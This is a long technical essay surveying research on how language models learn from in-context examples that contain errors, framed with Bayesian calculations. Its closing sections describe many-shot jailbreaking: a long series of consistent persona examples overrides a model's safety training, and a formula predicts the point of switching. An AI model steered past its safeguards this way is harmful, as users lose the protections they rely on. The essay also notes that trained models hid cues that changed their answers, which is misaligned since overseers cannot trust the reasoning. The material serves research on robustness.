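With an error rate of one in a million, rule A gives the eight examples a probability of only about one in a million. If both hypotheses start out equally likely, the new hypothesis leads by almost 14,000 to 1. With an error rate of 10%, rule A leads by 3.4 to 1. The two are equally likely at an error rate of about 1.5%. A Bayesian who expects fewer errors than that will start to doubt that there is one rule after a single exception.

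If the Bayesian learner assumes that the rule is drawn separately for each example, it predicts the query's rule the same way it predicts a coin flip. With one B in eight examples, the probability that the query follows B is (1 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 20%. The table gives the probability that the correct answer to the query follows B, for this learner and for two that assume a single rule.

| Learner | Three right, one wrong | Five right, one wrong | Seven right, one wrong |
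|---|---|---|---|
| One rule, 10% errors | 1.2% | 0.02% | 0.0002% |
| One rule, 40% errors | 31% | 16% | 8% |
| New rule for each example | 33% | 25% | 20% |

All of these probabilities are below one half. A learner that chose the most likely answer would therefore follow rule A every time and lose no accuracy. A learner that drew its answers at random, using the probabilities in the last row, would lose 20 to 33 points, which is more than the average drop of 16. But the models in the experiment did not draw their tokens at random.

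### Forecasts and answers

Jiao and colleagues also measured the models' forecasts more directly with the logit lens, which converts the vector at a given layer of a network into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last. For this test, the prompt had three right examples and one wrong one, and asked for the name of the operator. In the results they highlight, the right operator ended with a probability of 0.39 and the wrong one with 0.22. With four right examples, the figures were 0.53 and zero.

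The wrong operator thus received 36% of the combined probability of the two operators. This is close to both the 33% expected from a Bayesian who expects a new rule for each example and the 31% expected from one who assumes a single rule and 40% errors. With eight examples, the first would give the wrong operator 20% and the second 8%, so repeating the measurement on longer prompts could distinguish between them.

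Neither learner explains the answers. If every prompt produced a forecast near this average, choosing the most likely answer would always give A. So either the forecasts vary widely between prompts with the same number of right and wrong examples, or the written reasoning sometimes goes wrong. For a learner that treats the examples as equally informative, either would be a failure of inference that no choice of error rate would fix.

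A strict Bayesian could sensibly answer by rule B if it thought the rule might change partway through the prompt. When the wrong example comes last, a single change from A to B explains all eight examples, so B is the best answer if the Bayesian thinks changes are more likely than errors. When the wrong example comes earlier, the later ones follow A again. This Bayesian would therefore lose nearly all its accuracy when the wrong example came last and none when it came anywhere else. No model's accuracy fell by more than 58 points at any position, so none of the models behaved this way consistently. The prompt also referred to "the mathematical operator", in the singular, which did not suggest a change.

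The size of the drop depended on the position of the wrong example. For all three learners in the table, position would make no difference, because they treat the examples as exchangeable. Such a dependence can arise if a model discounts older examples, as some models seem to do with coin flips.

The rule might also depend on the numbers. For example, a Bayesian who allows no errors could suppose that sums containing a 7 use subtraction, and would then follow the wrong example whenever the query resembled it. Jiao and colleagues varied the position of the wrong example but did not report whether its similarity to the query mattered. If similarity did matter, the case for a strict likelihood would be stronger.

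### Attention heads that carry the error

To find out where the models represent the two rules, Jiao and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal vectors. Each probe was trained to detect whether any of the four examples in a prompt used a particular operator. When one example was wrong, the probes detected both operators, most clearly in the early and middle layers. The logit lens gave almost no probability to either operator until the late layers, where both rose together. Jiao and colleagues conclude that the models first encode the conflicting rules and only later choose between them.

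The probes are weak evidence about what goes wrong. Their training data included prompts where only one example in four used the operator, so they learned to detect even a single example. Their success shows that the network's vectors retain the wrong example, but a perfect Bayesian would also need to retain it to weigh it. The probes and the logit lens also used prompts that asked for the operator directly, while the accuracy test let the models reason first.

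Jiao and colleagues next intervened in the attention heads, which move information between tokens. They looked for heads that attend unusually strongly to one position and whose output changes a lot when the example there becomes wrong. They call these vulnerability heads and found them mostly in early and middle layers. In late layers they found susceptible heads, whose support for the right operator over the wrong one falls most when a wrong example appears. They then masked 5, 8 or 10 heads of one kind and reran the operator task. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on prompts with a wrong example.

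| Model | Vulnerability heads masked | Susceptible heads masked | Random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | +1.6% to +8.5% | +8.2% to +10.3% | −0.9% to −4.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.9% to +1.9% | +1.6% to +1.9% | −0.4% to −4.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0% to +11.1% | +0.9% to +4.3% | −0.7% to −4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.0% to +4.6% | +1.3% to +2.0% | −0.9% to −4.9% |

A relative gain of 11% would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 67%. The heads therefore cause some of the errors, at least in the smaller models. In Qwen3 4B, whose wrong answers most often followed the wrong example, masking the heads improved accuracy by less than 2%. Either this model had little accuracy to recover or most of its errors have another cause. Jiao and colleagues report these gains only for prompts with a wrong example. Llama 3.2 3B scored only 69% to 83% on correct prompts, so masking some of its heads might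 have helped on those prompts too.

Masking the vulnerability heads also reduced the variance of the drop across positions by 12% to 23%, which again suggests a failure of inference rather than a strict likelihood. The susceptible heads are harder to interpret because any Bayesian must move some support towards B when an example follows B, so these heads might be doing something useful but too strongly. In Qwen3 4B, the two tasks shared ten of their top 20 susceptible heads but only four of their top 20 vulnerability heads. The late stage may therefore be a fairly general mechanism for choosing between rules.

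Replacing the wrong output with a number that no operator gives, such as 7 ? 2 = 613, would help separate the two explanations. Accuracy should fall less if the errors come from attention heads that pass on the rule of whichever example they attend to most, because the altered example has no rule to pass on. If the cause is instead a likelihood with almost no room for errors, the altered example should still reduce the probability that the model assigns to a single rule.

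### False labels in familiar tasks

Earlier studies gave models false labels for tasks the models could already do, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. These studies are mostly of historical interest now because they used models from 2019 to 2023, but they show how prior knowledge can hide the effect of errors.

Suppose a Bayesian thinks it 1,000 times more likely that "positive" and "negative" have their usual meanings than that someone has swapped them. If the Bayesian expects 40% of labels to be wrong, the wrong labels must outnumber the right ones by 18 before the swapped meanings become more likely, compared with only four if the expected error rate is 10%. A model can therefore ignore a wrong label because of a strong prior, even if its likelihood assumes a low error rate.

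Average accuracy dropped only slightly in Min and colleagues' 2022 experiments with random labels, mentioned earlier. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that this average hid large differences between tasks. Across 17 datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of wrong labels. At that rate, one wrong label in eight would lower accuracy by about 4 points and one in four by about 8, both well below the average drop of 16 points in Jiao and colleagues' unfamiliar tasks. The rate reached 0.8 for a hate-speech dataset. It was low in tasks that the models could hardly do even with correct labels, so low sensitivity to errors doesn't always indicate robustness.

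Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, found that much of the benefit of examples came from showing the model which labels to use and how to write them. Wrong labels left this benefit almost intact, which they think explains why Min and colleagues saw so little effect from wrong labels. But in the operator task, knowing that the answer should be a number helps little.

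Reversed labels affected large models much more than small ones. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples of each class and reversed a growing share of the labels. When they reversed all of them, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it was mostly following the reversed labels. Small models hardly changed their answers, probably because they learned little from the labels rather than because they expected errors. When Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", which a model can connect to the classes only by learning from the examples, small models lost much more accuracy than large ones.

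Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on tasks phrased as instructions, made Google's PaLM models better at learning the meaningless labels but less likely to follow reversed ones. Since the tuned models were better at learning from examples, their weaker response to reversed labels suggests a stronger prior.

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) swapped the labels consistently, so that all inputs of one class received the same wrong label. With 40 examples, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J was 28 points less accurate than with correct labels. When only half of the labels were wrong, the gap was 12 points. They also used the logit lens, which reads a prediction from each layer. Accuracy with correct and wrong labels was similar in the early layers and diverged at around layer 13 or 14. With wrong labels, stopping at layer 16 gave better answers than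 running the whole network.

Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to late attention heads that look back at earlier inputs of the same class and copy their labels. Removing five of these heads, about 1% of the total, reduced the accuracy gap between correct and false labels by 38.9% on average over 14 datasets and hardly affected accuracy with correct labels. The effect was larger than in Jiao and colleagues' study, but it is weaker evidence of faulty inference, because a Bayesian who sees a prompt with consistently wrong labels should eventually conclude that the labels have new meanings and use them. Heads that copy the labels may help a model do this. In Jiao and colleagues' prompts, most examples were right, so following the wrong one was clearly a mistake.

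### DeepSeek-R1 and mislabelled reviews

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the reversed-label test on DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons at length before it answers. Each prompt contained 32 labelled sentences from film reviews, 16 for each label, and no instructions. The table gives the accuracy on 100 new sentences, measured against their original labels.

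| Wrong labels | Accuracy | Average length of reasoning, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 407 |
| 25% | 94% | 769 |
| 50% | 74% | 1,542 |
| 75% | 30% | 2,412 |
| 100% | 6% | 1,184 |

Eight wrong labels among 32 made little difference to DeepSeek-R1, whose accuracy was 94%. A Bayesian who expected very few wrong labels would have reacted more strongly. Suppose the Bayesian starts with equal belief that the labels have their usual meanings and that they are random. With an expected error rate of 1% under the usual meanings, eight wrong labels favour random labels by about 3 million to 1, and the Bayesian could only guess. With an expected error rate of 10%, the evidence still favours the usual meanings by 3.4 to 1. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy therefore points to a fairly tolerant likelihood, a very strong prior, or both.

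When half of the 32 labels were wrong, the examples supported the usual meanings and the swapped ones equally. A Bayesian who considered only these two tasks would rely on the prior and keep nearly full accuracy, but DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell to 74%. A third hypothesis, that the labels were random, could explain this drop. A Bayesian who initially considered random labels and the usual meanings equally likely, and expected 10% errors under the usual meanings, would favour random labels by about 13 million to 1 after seeing 16 wrong labels.

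In one published reasoning trace, DeepSeek-R1 seems to reason like a learner that allows no errors in its examples. Three quarters of the labels were wrong, and the model considered whether someone had reversed them, but it dropped the idea because some examples didn't fit. After trying other patterns, it settled on the rule that a sentence is positive if it has an even number of e's. A reasoner that accepted some mistakes would have found a reversal with 25% errors much more plausible. Marjanović and colleagues chose this trace to illustrate overthinking, so it may not be typical, but it shows that searching for a perfect fit can lead to an absurd rule.

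### Correct examples can also hurt

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) reduced models' accuracy without using any wrong labels in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*. They edited film reviews to reverse their meaning and updated the labels to match. For example, "I can say … that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say …", and its label changed from positive to negative. They then tested the models on ordinary reviews.

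Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell from 96.4% with 32 unedited examples to 56.9% with 32 edited ones, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. When Qiu and colleagues instead replaced examples with neutral facts, such as that the sun rises in the east, accuracy fell only slightly, so the models had not simply lost track of the task. The edited reviews barely affected the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models.

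A likelihood that allows too few mistakes can't explain this result, because the examples contained no mistakes. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the edited examples change what a model infers about what inputs to expect and which features matter. For instance, a model might come to treat negation as the key to the task and misjudge reviews without it. This could still be Bayesian inference, but the problem would be the hypotheses the model considers rather than its allowance for errors.

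The position of the edited examples also mattered, but its effect differed between models. When 24 of the 32 examples were edited, Llama 2 7B scored 81.1% with the edited examples first and 77.6% with them last. Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.4% and 97.1%. If models generally gave less weight to older examples, both would have scored lower with the edited examples last, but only Llama 2 7B did.

### Tests of larger models

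Jiao and colleagues' largest model had only 8 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to the models most people use now. In *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (July 2026), Si and Zhang asked models to infer how a program transforms text and changed one example in each of 20 tasks. The scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all fell from 100% to 0%, which seems at first to show that the problem is worse in larger models.

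In these tasks, however, only one example separated the correct rule from a rival, and Si and Zhang changed that example. Suppose a prompt turns "Plato" into "Plato", "Homer" into "Homer" and "Grace Hopper" into "Grace". The first two examples fit both keeping the first word and keeping the last, so only the third distinguishes the two rules. If someone changes its output to "Hopper", all three examples fit the rule of keeping the last word. A Bayesian who expects 10% errors and had no prior preference between the rules would now favour this one by 9 to 1. Switching rules, as the models did, therefore follows from Bayes' rule and gives no evidence of thin tails.

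Random errors are a better test because they don't support any particular rival rule. *Patterns Over Principles* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 ten examples of a rule, warned them that some might be wrong, and asked for a Python function that implements the rule. A task counted as solved only if the function was right on all ten test inputs. The table shows the share of tasks solved when the models answered without written reasoning.

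| Task | GPT-4o, no errors | GPT-4o, one wrong example | DeepSeek-V3, no errors | DeepSeek-V3, one wrong example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar cipher | 68.3% | 75.3% | 50.0% | 24.3% |
| Atbash cipher | 48.0% | 34.7% | 21.7% | 15.3% |
| Operations on lists | 39.9% | 36.9% | 43.1% | 40.8% |

The Caesar cipher shifts every letter by the same number of places, so nine intact words leave hardly any doubt about the rule. A Bayesian who allowed for one garbled word would lose no accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 lost half of its accuracy, as one might expect from a learner that accepts only functions that fit all ten examples. But GPT-4o did better with the wrong example than without it, and accuracy on lists fell by only 2 to 3 points. A strict likelihood alone would not produce this pattern. Asking for a complete program also tests more than the choice between rules, since a model might recognise the shift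 and still write faulty code.

Longer prompts seem to protect considerably against wrong examples. *MIR-Bench* (Yan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, with 64, 256 or 1,024 examples, of which between one in 64 and three in four were wrong. Accuracy fell only slightly when fewer than one in eight were wrong. In general, telling the models about the errors made no significant difference. If the models had treated every example as correct by default, the warning should have helped.

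These results don't show what a large model would do with seven right examples and one wrong one. As with TabPFN's large tables, the right examples had a much bigger majority. When eight of 64 examples are wrong, the right ones outnumber them by 48 instead of 6. None of these three tests gave a large model seven examples of one unfamiliar rule and one example of another. Jiao and colleagues' prompts would work for this without changes, and putting the wrong example in each of the eight positions for 60 queries would take only 480 prompts.

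## Language models trained on contexts that contain errors

Training on contaminated data made small neural estimators resistant to outliers, and similar training might stop a language model from following one wrong example among many right ones. But web text contains many mistakes, so ordinary pretraining may already have trained models to allow for some errors.

### What ordinary training might teach

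Suppose a web page lists fifty countries and their capitals, with one capital wrong. A model that drops the pattern after the wrong entry will predict the next entries badly, so training to lower the log loss favours a model that keeps to the pattern. This assumes that most errors are isolated, but errors in web text may cluster. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, also argue that web text rarely contains a mistake followed by its correction, because writers who notice a mistake delete it. So it is unclear how well pretraining teaches a model to tolerate errors.

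Ye and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial school-maths problems. In some of the training data, a program had inserted wrong steps into the solutions and followed each with its correction. Models trained on these solutions solved more problems than models trained on the same number of tokens without errors, even when about half the steps had an inserted error. Adding such data after error-free pretraining did not significantly improve accuracy with LoRA, which trains only a small number of extra weights, but updating all the weights did help, given enough data. Detecting errors was much easier to teach. After very light fine-tuning, a model pretrained only on correct solutions could detect wrong steps with over 99% accuracy. These were errors in solution steps, not in examples, but the results suggest that a little fine-tuning may teach a model to notice an error without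 teaching it what to do next.

Models can also tolerate errors that were absent from their training data. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained a small transformer on clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then tested it on sequences with some numbers blanked out or replaced. Its accuracy fell to 50% only when 40% of the numbers were corrupted. After fine-tuning on sequences with half the numbers corrupted, its accuracy was 50% even with 90% corrupted, and its accuracy on clean sequences hardly changed. At 90% corruption, the last two numbers are both intact only about 1% of the time, so the model must have learned to use numbers further back. However, training with 90% of the numbers corrupted reduced accuracy on clean sequences to 60%.

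The same kind of fine-tuning helped Llama 3 8B less consistently. The gains were clearest on reading comprehension and smaller on multiple-choice questions, and no single corruption rate was best. The corrupted prompts had words missing, replaced or misspelled, or contained irrelevant sentences, but none contained a false example.

Instruction tuning might reduce any tolerance for errors that pretraining creates. If every example in the tuning prompts is correct, a model can lower its loss by relying on each one completely. This is also only an argument, but *Contrast Matters* (2026) provides some indirect support. It studies fine-tuning with labelled examples in the prompt, on tasks such as translation and database queries. When those examples closely resembled the query, the models became more likely to copy labels from the prompt. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples restored robustness.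 A model that has learned to copy from the most similar example would be especially vulnerable to errors in that example.

*POSIX* (2024) measures how much models' responses change when a prompt changes slightly. For several kinds of variation, instruction-tuned models were more sensitive than the base models they came from. However, the variations did not include wrong labels, and the instruction-tuned PaLM models described earlier were less likely to follow reversed labels. A direct test of the argument would measure how a wrong example affects the same model before and after instruction tuning.

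### Training on distracting text

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, compared several ways to make models resist distracting text. They added one of three distractors to questions from 11 datasets: a random document, an unrelated chat, or a "hard negative" (a passage written to resemble the question without helping to answer it). Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 48.0 with hard negatives.

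For training, they built NoisyInstruct, a dataset of questions alone, questions with a helpful hint, questions with a distractor, and questions with both. They used it for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, and for two kinds of reinforcement learning. One rewarded only correct final answers, while the other also rewarded the model for identifying the helpful information in the prompt. The table gives average scores with distractors present.

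| Model | Distractor | Untrained | Prompting | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward for answer | Reward for answer and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Document | 35.7 | 34.8 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | Chat | 34.8 | 32.6 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | Hard negative | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Document | 11.6 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Chat | 23.0 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
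| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Hard negative | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | Document | 45.5 | 45.6 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | Chat | 49.4 | 48.6 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | Hard negative | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The last score in the first row corrects the 55.5 printed by Lee and colleagues to 44.6, the harmonic mean of the 11 scores they list. This reduces the improvement from 55% to 25%. The harmonic mean gives great weight to the lowest score. For the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with hard negatives, the reward for answer and source quadrupled the harmonic mean, but the ordinary average rose by only 58%, from 26.8 to 42.4.

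Supervised fine-tuning made results worse in eight of the nine rows, which Lee and colleagues attribute to models losing earlier skills. They also tried three context-engineering methods, which rewrite the prompt or keep notes outside it, and found no noticeable improvement. Reinforcement learning worked best, although the gains for the largest model were small. Some of the gain may come from better answers in general, since they say that the reward for sources also improved performance without distractors.

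Irrelevant text poses a different problem from a false example. If a passage is equally probable under every task, its likelihood cancels out of Bayes' rule, so a Bayesian ignores it whatever error rate they assume. A false example is more probable under some tasks than others, so its effect depends on the assumed error rate. A model could therefore learn to ignore unrelated chats without learning anything about wrong labels. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) suggests that training on perturbed instructions may help models cope with noisy ones, but they could likewise learn this without learning anything about wrong labels.

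### Training on corrupted tokens

In *DSL-LLaDA*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on text in which some visible tokens were unreliable. They started with LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, which generates text by filling in a row of masks over several steps, using the text on both sides. In LLaDA's original training, every token was either correct or masked. Yu and colleagues continued the training for 1,000 steps with varying amounts of random noise added to the tokens. A token with a lot of noise looked like a mask, and one with moderate noise looked like a random word. The model was always trained to predict the original token.

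The test masked 30% of the tokens in 100 texts and replaced some of the visible ones with random tokens. With half of the visible tokens corrupted, models trained on unreliable context filled in 23% to 30% of the masks correctly, compared with about 12% for models trained only with masking. One masking-only model was a control given the same 1,000 extra training steps on the same data. It scored almost exactly the same as the original LLaDA, so the improvement came from exposure to corruption rather than from extra training.

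The next table shows how well the models corrected visible errors. The first two columns of results are for texts with 30% random tokens. The last two are for texts with plausible substitutions, which replaced a name, number or word with a similar one.

| Training | Random tokens corrected | Correct tokens preserved | Names and numbers corrected | Similar words corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaDA | 5.9% | 89.3% | 15.1% | 10.2% |
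| Extra steps, masking only | 10.4% | 90.6% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Extra steps, some tokens replaced at random | 55.7% | 71.0% | 30.3% | 29.7% |
| Extra steps, noise added to tokens | 48.5% | 98.7% | 3.0% | 3.4% |

A model that changed nothing in a text with 30% random tokens would leave 70% of the tokens correct. By the table's figures, the model trained with noise would raise this to about 84%, while the one trained with random replacements would lower it to 66%, because it changes so many correct tokens, as if errors were more common than they are.

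The model trained with noise almost never corrected plausible substitutions, and corrected them less often than the original LLaDA did. This is a serious limitation here, because wrong examples, such as a wrong nationality, are usually plausible. The failure may depend on how the noise was designed. In a separate test, a variant whose training tokens were all either nearly hidden or nearly clear corrected 77.4% of the words that had been replaced with similar ones, while the corresponding model with the standard noise corrected 19.5%.

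### Training on a Bayesian's answers

A more direct approach is to calculate a Bayesian's answers and train a language model to give them. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that Linlu Qiu and others had trained this way. The models recommend one of three flights in each of five rounds, and after each round they learn which flight the user preferred. The user's preferences for departure time, duration, stops and price are hidden and stay fixed. One version of Gemma 2 9B was trained on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian, and another on the user's true choices.

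The first version agreed with the Bayesian 84% of the time and the second 69%. In principle, training on enough true choices should also teach the model to make Bayesian forecasts, by the log-loss argument. The Bayesian's answers probably help because they are less noisy. Early in a conversation, the user's choice often depends on preferences that no one could have inferred yet.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested whether the models use their internal beliefs. They replaced part of a model's internal state with an average taken from conversations that strongly indicated a particular preference, then checked whether the recommendation changed when it should under Bayes' rule and stayed the same otherwise. With the two kinds of case weighted equally, the version trained on the Bayesian's answers was right 77% of the time and the other version 52%. Fine-tuning therefore changed more than the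 final answers, although the better version still didn't use its beliefs fully.

This model may still be misled by mistaken evidence. The simulated users in the training data always chose the flight that suited them best. When Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced one choice with a random one, the model's agreement with the Bayesian did not change significantly, but the Bayesian's accuracy at predicting the user fell from 81% to 68%. With three random choices, it fell to 42%. If all the random choices came before the final round, they misled the Bayesian, and a model that copied its answers perfectly would make the same errors. A random choice in the final round would lower accuracy because it is unpredictable. The study also covers only one highly structured task and models of up to 9 billion parameters.

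The remedy would be a teacher that expects mistakes. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) also trains language models on a Bayesian's behaviour, and chooses the teacher's likelihood separately for each task. For film recommendations, it uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which a user prefers film A to film B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the difference in how much the user values them. This allows for errors when the films are about equally good, but if d is 10, the user picks the worse film only about once in 22,000 comparisons. To allow for careless answers, one could assume that the user picks at random 5% of the time. The probability of the wrong choice would then never fall below 2.5%, and a single careless answer could not outweigh many careful ones.

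### Errors that training did not include

The best evidence on transfer to new kinds of error comes from consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer with and without a misleading cue. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on prompts in which a user suggests an answer, then tested it with other cues, including an example with a wrong label. Before training, the wrong example made GPT-3.5 choose the indicated answer 36 percentage points more often than it otherwise would. Training reduced this effect to 10 points, compared with 28 for a control trained without cues. Across eight kinds of cue absent from training, the average effect fell from 43 to 27 points.

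In this test, the wrong example asked the same question as the query, so the model only had to avoid copying its answer and didn't have to infer a rule from conflicting examples. The training also taught the model to give suggested answers no weight, since they were right only by chance. A Bayesian who expects occasional errors would still learn from an example but trust it less.

Later results were less consistent. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained two models on prompts with arguments for wrong answers. The original method reduced the average effect of five other cues on Llama 3.1 8B but not on GPT-OSS-20B. It also made both models less likely to mention a cue that had changed their answer, so a model's written reasoning may not reveal whether a wrong example influenced it. A new method, which rewards the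 model for choosing the suggested answer equally often with and without the cue, reduced the average effect of the five cues on both models.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained a language model on prompts with rare wrong examples and measured the influence curve before and after. For such an experiment, a program could generate prompts with eight examples, where each output is the input plus a hidden constant and a little normal noise. The program would replace each output with a random number between 0 and 999 with a probability of 5%, so about a third of the prompts would contain an error and 6% would contain more than one. The answer to the query would follow the rule exactly, so that ignoring errors lowers the loss.

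Two controls would receive the same amount of training. One would train on prompts without gross errors, to measure the effect of extra training. The other would train on prompts with larger normal noise in every output, which should make the model rely a little less on every example. Ye and colleagues' results suggest updating all the weights instead of using LoRA. Mixing in ordinary training data might prevent the forgetting that Lee and colleagues found.

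Researchers would change one output by larger and larger amounts, in each of the eight positions, and record the centre of the model's forecast before and after training. If, only after training, the forecast at first moves with the changed output but then returns as the change grows, the training has made the model discount gross errors. The training may have changed the implicit likelihood, so that the model discounts outputs that are improbable given the other examples, or the model may have learned a filter that recognises the errors used in training, for instance by their size. Garg and Beck found that the earliest layers of pretrained models contain enough information to tell corrupted prompts from clean ones almost perfectly, so a simple filter may be easy to learn.

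The table gives the results that would distinguish these explanations.

| Test after training | Changed likelihood | Learned filter | Less trust in all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output moves further from the rule | Influence rises, then falls towards zero | Influence disappears once the output looks like a training error | Influence keeps growing, but more slowly than before |
| All eight outputs are unusually large but agree | The model follows them | The model discounts them | The model follows them |
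| One small output among seven large ones | The model discounts the small output | The model may follow the small output | The small output keeps most of its influence |

For the second and third tests to be fair, the hidden constant should usually be small in training but occasionally large. If it were never large, even an exact Bayesian would treat eight large outputs as eight errors.

The researchers should also test other kinds of errors, such as outputs swapped between two examples, or a single example that follows another rule, as in the prompts of Jiao and colleagues. If the model discounts these as well, a filter for absurd numbers can't explain its behavior. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because a likelihood learned from random numbers may give little probability to other errors. Suppose seven examples follow rule A and one follows rule B. A Bayesian who expects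 5% of outputs to be random numbers from 0 to 999 gives any particular wrong number a probability of only 0.00005. If this Bayesian starts with equal probabilities that all examples follow rule A and that each example draws its rule anew, they end up favoring the second hypothesis by about 400 to 1. If they instead expect 5% of outputs to follow the other rule, they favor the single rule by 2.5 to 1. The model should therefore be compared with the exact Bayesian answer for each kind of error, not with complete immunity to errors.

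Training could also reduce the influence of a wrong example by changing the prior, so that the model is more certain of the rule before it reads any examples. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) fits a formula to a model's performance as the number of examples grows, with separate terms for the prior over tasks and for how efficiently the model learns from each example. Fitting this formula before and after training, on rules that the training did not include, would show whether the prior or the learning efficiency had changed.

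## Examples and claims chosen to mislead

Training on random errors prepares a model for accidental mistakes, but someone who wants to mislead it can choose examples that contain nothing unusual, or supply so many that the honest ones are in the minority. Student-t noise and similar remedies limit the influence of extreme values, so they don't help when no value is extreme. If most of the examples are misleading, these remedies can do harm by discounting the honest examples as outliers.

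True examples can mislead too. Suppose a Bayesian wants to know whether a coin is fair or lands heads two thirds of the time, and someone reports eight flips, all heads. If those were the only flips, the report favours the biased coin by (4/3)⁸, or about 10 to 1. If the person flipped the coin a hundred times and reported only eight of the heads, the report is almost no evidence either way, because either coin would almost certainly have produced at least eight heads. A Bayesian who assumes there were only eight flips uses the wrong likelihood, even though every reported flip is genuine.

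### One source or many

Examples from the same source can all be wrong. Suppose a source is honest with probability 0.9. An honest source supports every true claim and no false ones, while a dishonest source supports both. If the source is dishonest, all its examples will therefore support a claim even when it is false.

If each example has its own source, and each source is honest or dishonest independently of the others, k examples all support a false claim with probability 0.1ᵏ. Seeing k supporting examples then multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by

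1 / 0.1ᵏ = 10ᵏ.

If all k examples come from one source, the probability that they all support a false claim is 0.1, regardless of k. The Bayes factor in favor of the claim is 10 whether there is one example or a thousand.

A Bayesian who starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the claim would end with odds of 100,000 to 1 in its favour after eight examples from separate sources. If the eight examples share a source, the odds are still 100 to 1 against. The Bayesian may not know whether the sources are separate. If they give a probability s to a shared source, the factor is

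1 / (0.1 · s + 0.1ᵏ · (1 − s)),

which never exceeds 10/s. With s = 1%, the limit is 1,000, so no number of examples could bring this Bayesian much beyond even odds.

To limit how much the examples can shift the odds in total, the likelihood must allow them to depend on each other. Allowing for more errors in each example is not enough. If each example came from a separate source that was dishonest with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, it would multiply the odds by 3.3 instead of 10, but eight examples would still multiply them by about 15,000. The usual formula for Bayesian in-context learning multiplies one factor per example, so it leaves out this dependence unless the hypotheses describe the source as well as the task. Testing whether the order of the examples matters would not reveal the omission, because order carries no information with or without the dependence.

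### Why consistent examples can change a model suddenly

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how consistent examples add up in a language model. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 statements, each with the answer that a certain persona would give when asked whether it would say such a thing. The personas included a narcissist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. The researchers then recorded the probability that the model would answer a new question as the persona would. For prompts alone, their formula is

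log odds of the persona = b + γ · N^(1−α).

Here N is the number of examples, b is the log of the prior odds, and γ is the strength of the evidence. A value of α between 0 and 1 makes later examples count for less than earlier ones. The persona becomes more likely than not when N passes

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

For example, with b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability of the persona's answer is about 5% after 9 examples, 15% after 18, 50% after 36 and 92% after 72. The log odds rise smoothly, at a slightly decreasing rate, but someone who looks only at the model's answers would see little change for a long time and then a rapid switch. Bigelow and colleagues connect this with many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long series of consistent examples overrides a model's safety training.

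If α is 0, every example multiplies the odds by the same factor, as examples from separate sources would. If α is between 0 and 1, each example adds less evidence than the one before, but the total still has no limit. In both cases, enough examples will overcome any prior, which could not happen if the model treated them as evidence from one possibly dishonest source.

The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on held-out data, and at 0.97 with the points at which the persona took over. The held-out data used different strengths of activation steering, a method that changes a model's internal state directly, but the same prompt lengths, so the high correlations are weak evidence about longer prompts. All the examples in a persona prompt agreed, so the results also don't show how a single contrary example would affect the curve.

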